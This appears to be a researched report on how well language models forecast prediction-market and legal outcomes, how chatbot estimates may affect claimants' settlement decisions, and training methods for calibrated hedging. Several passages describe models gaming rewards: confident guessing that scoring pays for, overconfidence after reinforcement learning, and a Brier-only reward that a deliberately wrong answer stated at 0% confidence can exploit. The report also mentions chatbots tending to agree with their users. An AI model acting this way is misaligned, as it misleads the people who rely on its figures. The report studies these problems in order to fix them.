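Prediction markets let people bet on future events and provide thousands of forecasting questions with clear answers. Li and colleagues used 3,000 questions from Polymarket to test four Claude models and two older Qwen models. About half the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The models saw only the question and could not search the web.

On these later questions, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. These were 11% to 15% better than the 0.216 scored by the base-rate baseline, which uses only how often such questions resolve as "yes", so reading the question helped the Claude models a little. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, which was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which was worse.

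Some of the answers could have been in the training data of three Claude models. But the best score came from Opus 4.1, whose training ended in March 2025, before any of these questions were resolved, so the small advantage over the baseline is probably real. The advantage did not grow with newer versions, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

Opus's main weakness was that it could not tell likely events from unlikely ones very well. Its ability to do so lowered its Brier score by only 0.034, while miscalibration raised the score by 0.012. Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score from 0.193 to 0.181, still far from the ideal of zero. Better hedging would make such a model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty more accurately, but it would not make the forecasts much more informative.

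The four Claude models also tended to make the same mistakes. On the later questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.75 across pairs. Agreement between two Claude models is therefore not strong confirmation that their answer is right.

The study provides little evidence about finance, because only 14 of the later questions were in that category. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices. They expect that web search would improve the forecasts, and cite a 2024 study in which models with search tools approached the calibration of human crowds. The scores are best read as a test of what the models could infer without looking anything up.

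### Overconfidence on Kalshi

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. All the questions closed in October or November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The correct answer was "yes" for 40%, so always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

Nel reported that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the base-rate baseline, and that GPT-5.2 had by far the worst. But the published figures suggest a mistake in the scoring. The prompt asked for an answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet gave a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead.

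If GPT-5.2 gave its confidence in its answer and the scorer read that number as the chance of "yes", its correct "no" answers were wrongly penalized. For example, a "no" with 95% confidence, for an event that did not happen, should have received a penalty of 0.0025 but would have received 0.9025. The other models except Opus 4.5 also often gave confidence in their answers, so the comparison with the baseline may mostly show which model followed the instruction.

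Nel also compared the models' confidence with how often their answers were wrong. These figures appear to mostly avoid the problem.

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Wrong answers when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 32% |

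All five models were overconfident, even though they were prompted to be calibrated. Even when their stated confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. The gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from about 5 percentage points for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Qwen3-235B.

The models were overconfident, yet all five answered "yes" less often than "yes" turned out to be correct, and GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 23% of the questions. A model can therefore be overconfident and still lean towards predicting that nothing will happen. Unlike with inflated estimates, an investor or claimant could not correct this by lowering every figure.

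### Do models favour famous companies?

None of these tests measured how much had been written about each company or event, but other studies come closer. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. For GPT-4o, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. The models also did better on companies that more investors held or looked up.

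The models also gave more wrong figures for large companies. Shah and colleagues suggest that models make up figures more often for companies they have some information about. With an obscure company, a model may be more likely to give no figure, which at least warns the user. The user gets no such warning when a model confidently gives a wrong figure for a famous company.

Models also recommend famous companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for investment advice in thousands of invented situations with different budgets, time horizons and risk tolerances. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model spreads its recommendations evenly over all the products it names and close to 1 if it gives nearly all of them to a few. The index averaged 0.95 for stocks, and the models consistently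 favoured Apple and Microsoft. Instructions to avoid the bias did not remove it.

A model with this preference could still estimate probabilities correctly. It could recommend Apple to everyone while correctly saying that Apple's shares might well do worse than the market. Apple and Microsoft are also among the largest companies in the world, so a fund that holds every stock in proportion to its market value puts far more money into them than into most others. To show that fame distorts a model's beliefs, researchers would have to ask the model for the chance that each stock beats the market, then check whether its forecasts were too high for well-known companies but not for obscure ones of similar size and risk.

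*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* cites one study in which models favoured large companies when the evidence about them conflicted, and another in which models were more confident about larger companies. Some of that extra confidence may be justified, because the shares of large companies usually fluctuate less. Survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out failed companies, could also make a model's optimism look accurate. Of the 164 papers on language models in finance that the paper reviewed, only 1.2% discussed this bias.

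Li and colleagues sorted the Polymarket questions by how much money people had bet on them, a rough measure of how prominent the events were. On the older questions, whose answers could have been in the models' training data, all four Claude models scored better on the most heavily traded third than on the least traded third. On the newer questions, they scored worse on the most heavily traded third. Prominence seems to have helped only when the models could recall the outcome. The differences were small, though, and people may bet more on questions that are hard to predict.

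*When LLMs Go Abroad*, a 2025 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yi, makes the most direct claim about coverage. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, the paper found that American models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms than Chinese models did, and attributed the gap to differences in media coverage and training data. If that is right, training data can change a model's financial forecasts. But the explanation concerns how much material about these firms each model was trained on, and a lack of bad news about a company is a different problem from too much material about record successes.

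## Reports from lawyers and clients

Many people now ask a chatbot a legal question before they see a lawyer, or instead of seeing one. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms. Nearly one in four US adults in the survey had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio's *The Science Behind Smarter Law* (2025) had reported a higher figure, more than half, but it included people who would only consider using AI. According to 2Civility, a website for lawyers, the 2025 report's consumer sample was 1,000 US adults.

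British attitudes look similar. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor. The most common reasons were speed and round-the-clock availability, followed closely by cost. All these figures cover legal questions of every kind, so the number of people who have asked AI what a claim is worth could be much smaller.

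### What lawyers report

Lawyers complain that clients' use of AI makes cases harder to settle. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, from November 2026, describes attorneys whose clients have unrealistic expectations, bring up irrelevant case law and question their lawyers' advice more often. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026), from the same month, describes two firms that now cover AI in their client agreements. At one, in Ohio, some clients had told the lawyers what outcome they expected based on AI advice, even when it contradicted the firm's own. At the other, in Ontario, clients had wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers.

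In a commentary for Bloomberg Government, *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (2025), Julie Villalobos, who runs an injury and bankruptcy firm in California, wrote that AI answers often draw on verdicts that made headlines, so injured people may overvalue their claims and reject fair offers. She gave no figures and described no client who had done this. A lawyer who hears an inflated figure from a client can't tell whether it came from press coverage, a leading question or the chatbot's tendency to agree with its user.

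Davies, a criminal defence lawyer in Kansas, has seen the effect of leading questions. Someone facing a charge asks how to get it dismissed, and the answer may then cover little of the evidence a prosecutor could present at trial. Users may also not think to mention a relevant fact. Davies gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late delivery is grounds for cancelling a contract, but doesn't mention having agreed by email to wait another week. An injured person who leaves out an old back problem could get an inflated estimate in the same way, even if newspaper coverage played no part.

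Lawyers also see an unrepresentative group of chatbot users. A person who gets a sensible figure from a chatbot and accepts the insurer's offer may never call a lawyer, while one who gets a huge figure has good reason to. Rose (2026) reports in *LeO* that the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, found signs of AI use in 51% of the complaint files it reviewed. Reading only those files could mislead someone into thinking that AI was encouraging people to complain.

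The Ombudsman also commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults, which suggested the opposite. Among people who had used AI to help decide whether to complain about a regulated service, 47% said it had influenced them not to, and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. The Ombudsman's case files don't include people who decided not to complain. The survey covered complaints about poor service rather than how people value claims, and the Ombudsman does not know what the AI tools told people or whether the advice was fair. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that chatbots raise everyone's expectations.

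Lawyers have a commercial interest too, because chatbots compete with them for clients. A lawyer who works for a share of the recovery may also prefer an early settlement to months of extra work, and so may see a client's reluctance to settle as unreasonable when it isn't. The lawyers' accounts may still be true. Several lawyers in different places describe similar conversations, and at least one client has probably turned down a good offer because of a chatbot. But to show that this happened, someone would have to publish the client's question, the chatbot's full answer, the offers and the final result together.

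The consumer surveys come a little closer to showing actual decisions. In the Uswitch survey, 18% of people, and 40% of the youngest adults, had made a personal decision based solely on a chatbot's advice. Nearly a quarter of those who had used AI for advice said it was wrong and caused a real problem, in some cases a financial loss. These are people's own judgments, and they cover health and relationships as well as money, so they don't show that an inflated estimate of a claim or an investment was to blame.

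### How well lawyers and litigants forecast

An inflated estimate from a chatbot does harm only if the client would otherwise have believed something more accurate. The alternative might be a lawyer's opinion or the client's own guess, and researchers have tested the accuracy of both.

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers in 44 US states to pick one of their cases due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and gave the probability of doing at least that well. After the cases ended, the researchers obtained the results from 481 lawyers.

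| Lawyers acting for | Number | Average stated chance | Achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendants | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendants | 65 | 50% | 44% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% |

The lawyers were overconfident by about 7 percentage points on average, and those acting for civil plaintiffs by more than 13. The five language models that answered prediction-market questions in Nel's test were overconfident by 5 to 16 points. The tasks differ too much to rank lawyers against models, but these figures give no reason to assume that a lawyer's stated confidence is much better calibrated than a model's.

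The average hides errors in both directions. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% but succeeded 63% of the time. Both groups' forecasts were too extreme, and following Kahneman and Tversky's advice to move an intuitive guess back towards the average would have improved them. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

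After their cases ended, 66% of the lawyers believed they had achieved their goal, but only 57% had. The interviewers did not remind them what they had originally said. Lawyers who remember their forecasts this favourably may struggle to learn from them, and may be too sure that a client's chatbot is wrong when the two disagree. The researchers had to leave out 331 cases because the trial was postponed until after the study ended, so slow cases are under-represented.

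Lawyers' estimates of amounts are harder to check, but rejected settlement offers give some indication. *Let's Not Make a Deal*, the California study by Kiser, Asher and McShane mentioned earlier, compared trial results with the last offers. In the 61% of cases where plaintiffs would have done at least as well by accepting, the average offer was $48,700 and the average award was $5,700. These plaintiffs had demanded an average of $565,800. Demands are bargaining positions rather than forecasts, but these plaintiffs, who all had lawyers, must have hoped for more than the offers they rejected.

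Clients were refusing good settlement offers well before chatbots existed. Kiser and colleagues cite earlier California studies in which plaintiffs made this mistake in 61% of trials in 1985–86 and 65% in 1990–91. Before blaming AI for such refusals today, a lawyer would need to know whether they have become more common.

Calling every such refusal a mistake is rather harsh, because it relies on hindsight. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $200,000. The claim is worth $80,000 on average before costs, so refusing a $50,000 offer may be sensible, even though the plaintiff will end up with nothing 60% of the time. The sample also comes from a publication that relies on lawyers to send in their results. It contains only cases that failed to settle, so it can't show how well lawyers value the much larger number of claims that settle.

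### How taking a side changes the estimate

People's estimates shift as soon as they take a side. *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which 160 students negotiated over a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a driver. The researchers randomly assigned the students to sides and gave everyone the same facts. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge would award, with a small reward for accuracy, and estimated what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.

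Students on the plaintiff's side predicted an award of $38,953 on average, and those on the defendant's side predicted $24,426. Their ideas of a fair settlement were even further apart, at $37,028 and $19,318. In a later experiment with the same case, the judge awarded $30,560. If that is the right standard, the plaintiffs' predictions were 27% too high and the defendants' were 20% too low. The students had not been injured and had only small rewards at stake, so an actual claimant might be even more biased. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar experiment with 468 law students, say that earlier research found overconfidence among both lawyers and law students when they represent a client.

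A chatbot's estimate of $35,000 for the motorcyclist would be too high but would still bring the average plaintiff in this experiment closer to the judge's award. An estimate of $300,000 would move the plaintiff further from it. Knowing which kind of estimate is more typical would require a test against actual US awards.

### How an inflated figure can prevent a settlement

Suppose a claimant has a 50% chance of winning $60,000 at trial, and each side would spend $8,000 on the trial. The trial is worth $30,000 to the claimant on average, before costs. As in Priest and Klein's model, a claimant who knows this should accept any settlement above $22,000, and the defendant's insurer should pay anything up to $38,000. The range is $16,000 wide because the two sides together save that much by avoiding a trial.

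Now let the claimant's expectation change while the insurer's stays correct.

| Source of the claimant's estimate | Expected from a trial | Least the claimant will accept | Range for settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | $30,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 to $38,000 |
| Slightly inflated chatbot estimate | $34,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 to $38,000 |
| Claimant's own guess, 27% too high | $38,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 to $38,000 |
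| Badly inflated chatbot estimate | $50,000 | $42,000 | None |

No settlement is acceptable to both sides once the claimant expects over $16,000 more than the insurer does. With the badly inflated estimate, the claimant refuses even the insurer's best offer of $38,000 and goes to trial, which leaves the claimant $22,000 on average after costs. The slightly inflated estimate makes a settlement easier than the claimant's own guess would have.

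Errors by defendants can also eliminate the settlement range. If the insurer's estimate is 20% too low, it expects to lose $24,000 and will pay at most $32,000. That leaves only $2,000 of room to negotiate with the optimistic claimant, and the talks would fail if a chatbot raised the claimant's estimate slightly more. Real claimants may be more flexible, since many would accept less than the average outcome to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

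*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports much the same pattern among 49 pairs of business students who negotiated over the motorcyclist's claim. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The plaintiff's prediction of the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

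Babcock and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They warned a randomly chosen half of the pairs that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student in those pairs to list the weaknesses in theirs. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In their earlier research, warning students about the bias without asking for a list had made no difference, because the students expected the bias to affect their opponents but not themselves.

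The same approach failed with practising lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some of the lawyers in their study to give reasons why they might not achieve their goal before estimating the probability that they would. The average estimate was 64% with or without the reasons, and eighteen lawyers declined to give any. Listing weaknesses may work better for people who have just read about a dispute than for lawyers who have spent months arguing one side of it. A claimant can easily ask a chatbot for the weaknesses in a claim before asking what it is worth, but reading a chatbot's list may have less effect than writing one, as the students did.

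## Training a model to hedge in proportion to what it knows

A chatbot could correct some of these misjudgments if its figures were accurate and it expressed only as much doubt as its track record justified. Developers can train a model towards this, but the most common training rewards do not encourage it, and some discourage it.

### Why a confident guess pays

Developers often train and test models on questions with known answers, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Suppose a model is asked which of six bands an award will fall into, and its best guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. Guessing earns a third of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model scores higher on average if it always guesses. Sounding certain also carries no penalty, because "definitely $20,000 to $50,000" scores the same as "possibly $20,000 to $50,000".

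Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under this kind of grading "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined gave no credit for admitting doubt. Adding a search tool does not change the incentive, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

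They propose to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold *t* in the question. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.5 the penalty is one point, so the one-in-three guess loses a third of a point on average and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. With *t* at 0.9 the penalty is nine points.

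Models can learn to admit uncertainty instead of answering. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the full reward for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model then declined to answer 55% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

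Declining to answer is a poor way for a model to express doubt about a legal claim. Nobody knows how an undecided claim will end, so a model that declined whenever it was unsure would never give an estimate. A claimant needs an estimate such as "about one in three", and a model learns to give such estimates only if its reward depends on them.

### What later training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next word, and the usual penalty for a bad prediction is a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues explain why this favours calibration. If a model gave some group of continuations too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. But this calibrates the model to its training text, where claims may succeed far more often than in real life.

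Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and this stage can damage its calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence of this, with charts of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. GPT-4 was well calibrated before this training but less so afterwards.

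*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained further on example answers were both better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. One reason may be that raters prefer confident answers. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, cite research showing that the programs developers use to imitate human raters give higher scores to answers that sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a separate finding that chatbots are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it.

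Later training can improve calibration on some questions and worsen it on others. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B by giving it one point for each right answer to questions that required combining facts from several passages. The expected calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on new questions of that type, but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other tests.

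Even the improved figure was poor. The model was right 63% of the time, and its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Together with the error of 0.37, this suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% on every answer.

### Adding a score for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy was to have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and to subtract a Brier penalty from the point for being right:

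reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model's best choice is to state *q* = *p*, and its average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The table applies this and three other rewards to the guess with a one-in-three chance of being right.

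| Reply | Point for being right | Brier penalty only | Point plus Brier penalty | Point plus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, "100% sure" | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 | minus infinity |
| Best guess, "33% sure" | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.11 | −0.30 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, "0% sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A point for being right rewards the accurate 33% and the false 100% equally. With the Brier penalty alone, the model can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. The combined reward ranks the best guess with the accurate confidence first. The last column adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails here because its penalties have no upper limit and can outweigh the point for being right.

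In the experiment, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the type of question used in training, while accuracy stayed about the same at 62%. On the six other tests, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement. But the model's stated confidence on those tests was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

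Instructions had much less effect than the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before answering, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis. This is consistent with the Kalshi test, in which all five models were overconfident even though Nel told them to be calibrated.

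Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem of deliberately wrong answers in another way. Their model first answered a question, and training then scored only its confidence in that fixed answer. This made the logarithmic score safe to use, once they capped the penalty for extreme confidence. They trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, where before training it had rated most of its answers 8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and it was still right 63% of the time.

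They then tested the same model on other subjects without retraining it. Its error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, on common-sense questions. Training a model to express the right level of confidence in its trivia answers therefore may not teach it to do the same when it estimates a whiplash claim.

### Learning from resolved questions

When a model is unsure of a trivia answer, it is unsure of its own memory, but the outcome of a pending lawsuit also depends on events that nobody can foresee. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore trained a model to forecast real events. They took 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and gave the model the news headlines available on a random date before each question closed. The model stated a probability,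 and its reward was the negative of the Brier score.

Training used each question once, in date order. When the questions were repeated, the model began to learn their outcomes instead of how to forecast.

Even with a good reward, a standard training method drove many forecasts towards 0% or 100%. The model makes several forecasts for each question, and the method favours those that score above their average. It divides the differences in score by their spread, so a small difference on one question counts as much as a large one on another.

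Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's two forecasts are 80% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.04, and if it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.36. Over many such events, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.04 on average. But dividing each difference by the spread of the two scores makes the differences all the same size. The 100% forecast scores better four times out of five, so the model learns to claim certainty.

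With this standard method, 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Without the division, only 8% were, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for that.

The best version used 100,000 extra computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later questions, it compared with the alternatives as follows.

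| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model's Brier score and the market's. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which supplied the extra questions.

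*FutureWorld* (2026) extends the method by letting a model search for its own evidence on questions that are still open, then rewarding it once they resolve. It also describes a 120-billion-parameter model that improved at forecasting after training with a Brier reward on about 10,000 resolved questions.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a claim with a 20% chance succeeds, a model that correctly forecast 20% is still penalised. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model based on single outcomes can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) instead uses market prices as stand-ins for the unknown true probabilities. Prices are less noisy than single outcomes, but a model trained on them also learns the market's mistakes.

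Ordinary injury claims have no betting market, but the success rate among similar closed claims could replace market odds if the records include claims that paid nothing.

### Training the wording

A claimant can miss a well-calibrated number in paragraphs of text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore define a model's writing as calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts.

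Llama 2 7B was trained in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same question, and a stronger model summarised them, giving each statement a confidence based on how often it appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten gave the same answer, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

In the second stage, a program acting as the reader read each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. Llama's reward rose with the probability this reader gave to the correct answer. A paragraph that sounded certain and was wrong therefore received a heavy penalty, while one that gave the right answer a 60% chance earned a moderate score.

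Human readers, told to set aside what they already knew, made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with a simulated reader, the benefit carried over to science questions, and the model also attached fairly well-calibrated confidence to the claims in short biographies.

This approach addresses blanket caveats, which scoring a separate number does not. "Every case is different" gives the reader no reason to change a forecast, so the model earns no reward for adding it to every reply. A statement such as "About 15 in 100 of these claims pay nothing" does change the forecast, and the outcomes then show whether the change was justified.

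The first stage is weak for legal estimates because agreement among a model's paragraphs shows that the model is consistent, not that it is right. If news coverage had given the model a distorted base rate, nine out of ten of its paragraphs might give the same inflated award, and the summary would state that award with 90% confidence. Only the second stage, which compares forecasts with real answers, could correct this.

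### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, changes the logarithm of the odds:

log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds)

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by *b* and adds *a*, with both numbers chosen to fit a set of cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, sets *a* to zero and adjusts only *b*, which moves all the forecasts towards 50% or all of them away from it.

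In the earlier example of 100 claims, the forecaster who neglected the base rate gave claims with a witness a 67% chance and the others a 36% chance, when the correct figures were 33% and 12.5%. In both groups the stated odds were four times the correct odds, so Platt scaling can correct every forecast by setting *a* to the logarithm of one quarter and leaving *b* at 1. Temperature scaling can't do this, because pulling 67% towards 50% cannot bring it down to 33%.

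*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares temperature scaling and Platt scaling on GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, fitting both with 1,000 examples with known answers. On a task about humour, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.329 to 0.136, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.031. The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, about the same as always answering 50%. Platt scaling lowered it only to 0.235, so the corrected confidence was right on average but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

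A correction can also make estimates worse if it assumes the wrong base rate. Saka had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read human rights cases and score each paragraph by how strongly it suggested a violation. A formula then combined these scores with the 89.8% rate of violations in the training cases, but only half of the 200 test cases had a violation. The calibration error was about 0.46 for both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 when the models gave one probability for the whole case.

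One of Saka's cases shows how this happened. The formula multiplies the prior odds by a ratio for each paragraph:

posterior odds = odds(*b*) × Π [odds(*pᵢ*) / odds(*b*)]

where *b* is 89.8% and *pᵢ* is the score of paragraph *i*. A paragraph scored at 70% leans towards a violation, but the formula counts it as evidence against one because 70% is below 89.8%. Opus gave the case's nine paragraphs scores between 56% and 97%, and a 70% chance of a violation overall. The formula turned those scores into a 12% chance, although the Court had in fact found a violation. It also treated the paragraphs as independent pieces of evidence when they were parts of one story.

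Saka then removed nearly all of the calibration error by adjusting a single number in the combined scores. However, the curve showing this was fitted and tested on the same cases, so the correction might work less well on new ones. A plain average of the paragraph scores had caused no such calibration problem, with an error of 0.16 for Opus and 0.13 for GPT-5.5.

### Ranges with a coverage guarantee

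Conformal prediction sets the width of a range by checking how wrong the model was on past cases. Suppose a developer wants an upper limit that nine in ten awards will stay under, and has 99 closed claims that the model did not train on. The developer divides each award by the model's estimate, sorts the 99 ratios, and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that ratio is 2.5, a new claim with an estimate of $20,000 gets an upper limit of $50,000.

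This works however bad the model is, because worse estimates produce a higher ratio and a higher limit. It requires only that the new claim come from the same population as the 99 old ones. It also works for claims that paid nothing, which have a ratio of zero.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the method gives a set of possible answers, which includes both yes and no when the evidence is unclear. In Saka's tests, these sets contained the true outcome at least as often as the target rate. With a 90% target, for example, the sets based on the two language models' combined scores contained it 91% and 92% of the time.

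Saka also used this approach to decide which cases a program could safely handle without a lawyer. With word-frequency scores and stricter thresholds, the program decided only 14% of 1,000 cases by itself and was right in 96.8% of those. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 89.8% of all cases. A separate limit on errors for the rare cases with no violation failed in 46% of trials because each trial had too few such cases to set the limit reliably.

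Coverage of 90% is only an average across injury claims. If nine in ten claims are minor and one in ten is severe, a model's ranges could reach 90% by containing every minor result and missing every severe one. Developers would need separate limits for each type of injury, and enough closed claims of each type to set them.

### A design for awards

These methods could be combined to train a model on what claims pay. The design that follows is a proposal and was untested in the work described above.

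For each claim, the model would state the chance *p*₀ of recovering nothing and the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the amount if something is paid. Damani and colleagues point out that scoring a full distribution over every possible answer is usually impractical for a language model. Awards are easier, because a few quantiles describe the amounts well enough. The reward could be

reward = −(*p*₀ − *z*)² − *k*(1 − *z*) × (sum of the pinball losses on the log amounts)

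where *z* is 1 if the claim paid nothing and 0 otherwise, and *k* sets how much the amounts matter. The Brier term trains the chance of nothing. The second term applies only to claims that paid, so zeros do not distort the quantiles.

Using logarithms stops a few enormous awards from dominating training. If the model's 90% quantile is $80,000 and the award is $20,000, the loss is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. If the award is $320,000, the loss is 0.9 × log 4, or 1.25. The losses would be the same if all three amounts were ten times as large. Logarithms keep the awards in the same order, so stating the true quantiles still minimizes the expected loss.

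The chance of payment and the distribution of payment amounts then have to be combined, because the median payment is higher than the median result across all claims, including those that pay nothing. If 15% of claims pay nothing, the median result is the 41% quantile of the payments, since (0.50 − 0.15)/0.85 = 0.41. In the human rights cases, the median payment was nearly twice the median result. A chatbot that quoted the median payment as the typical result would mislead people even if its payment quantiles were perfect.

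Developers would need to choose the training claims as carefully as the test cases, probably from the files of insurers or large law firms. They should also avoid dividing scores by their spread, because doing so led Turtel and colleagues' model to make extreme forecasts.

Finally, the model would turn its numbers into prose. To check the wording, another program could read the finished answer and estimate the chance of getting nothing and the three amounts. If those estimates differed from the model's, the wording would need to change.

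### A sample answer

Suppose someone strained their neck in a car crash, has $6,000 in medical bills, and asks what their claim is worth. A calibrated answer might read like this (the figures are invented for this example).

> Of 100 claims like yours, about 15 pay nothing. Half pay less than $12,000, and about 10 pay more than $45,000. These amounts are before legal fees and unpaid medical bills. The figures come from 2,300 closed claims in your state for neck and back strains after car crashes. Most were settled or dropped, and a few went to trial. In the whole group, 20 in 100 paid nothing. Your chances look a little better because the police report blames the other driver. Your medical bills are typical of the group, so they hardly change the amounts. The estimate could change a lot if a scan finds a lasting injury, if you had neck trouble before the crash, or if the other driver has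 little insurance. In a check on 400 more recent claims, 13 in 100 paid more than the top figure given, instead of the intended 10, so $45,000 may be slightly too low. A local lawyer can tell you the legal deadline for suing and whether anything about your case makes these figures a poor guide.

Each hedge in the answer is specific. "A little better" means 15 in 100 instead of 20, and the warning about the top figure is based on the method's record. A reader can also see which facts changed the estimate and ask for a new one if any of those facts are wrong.

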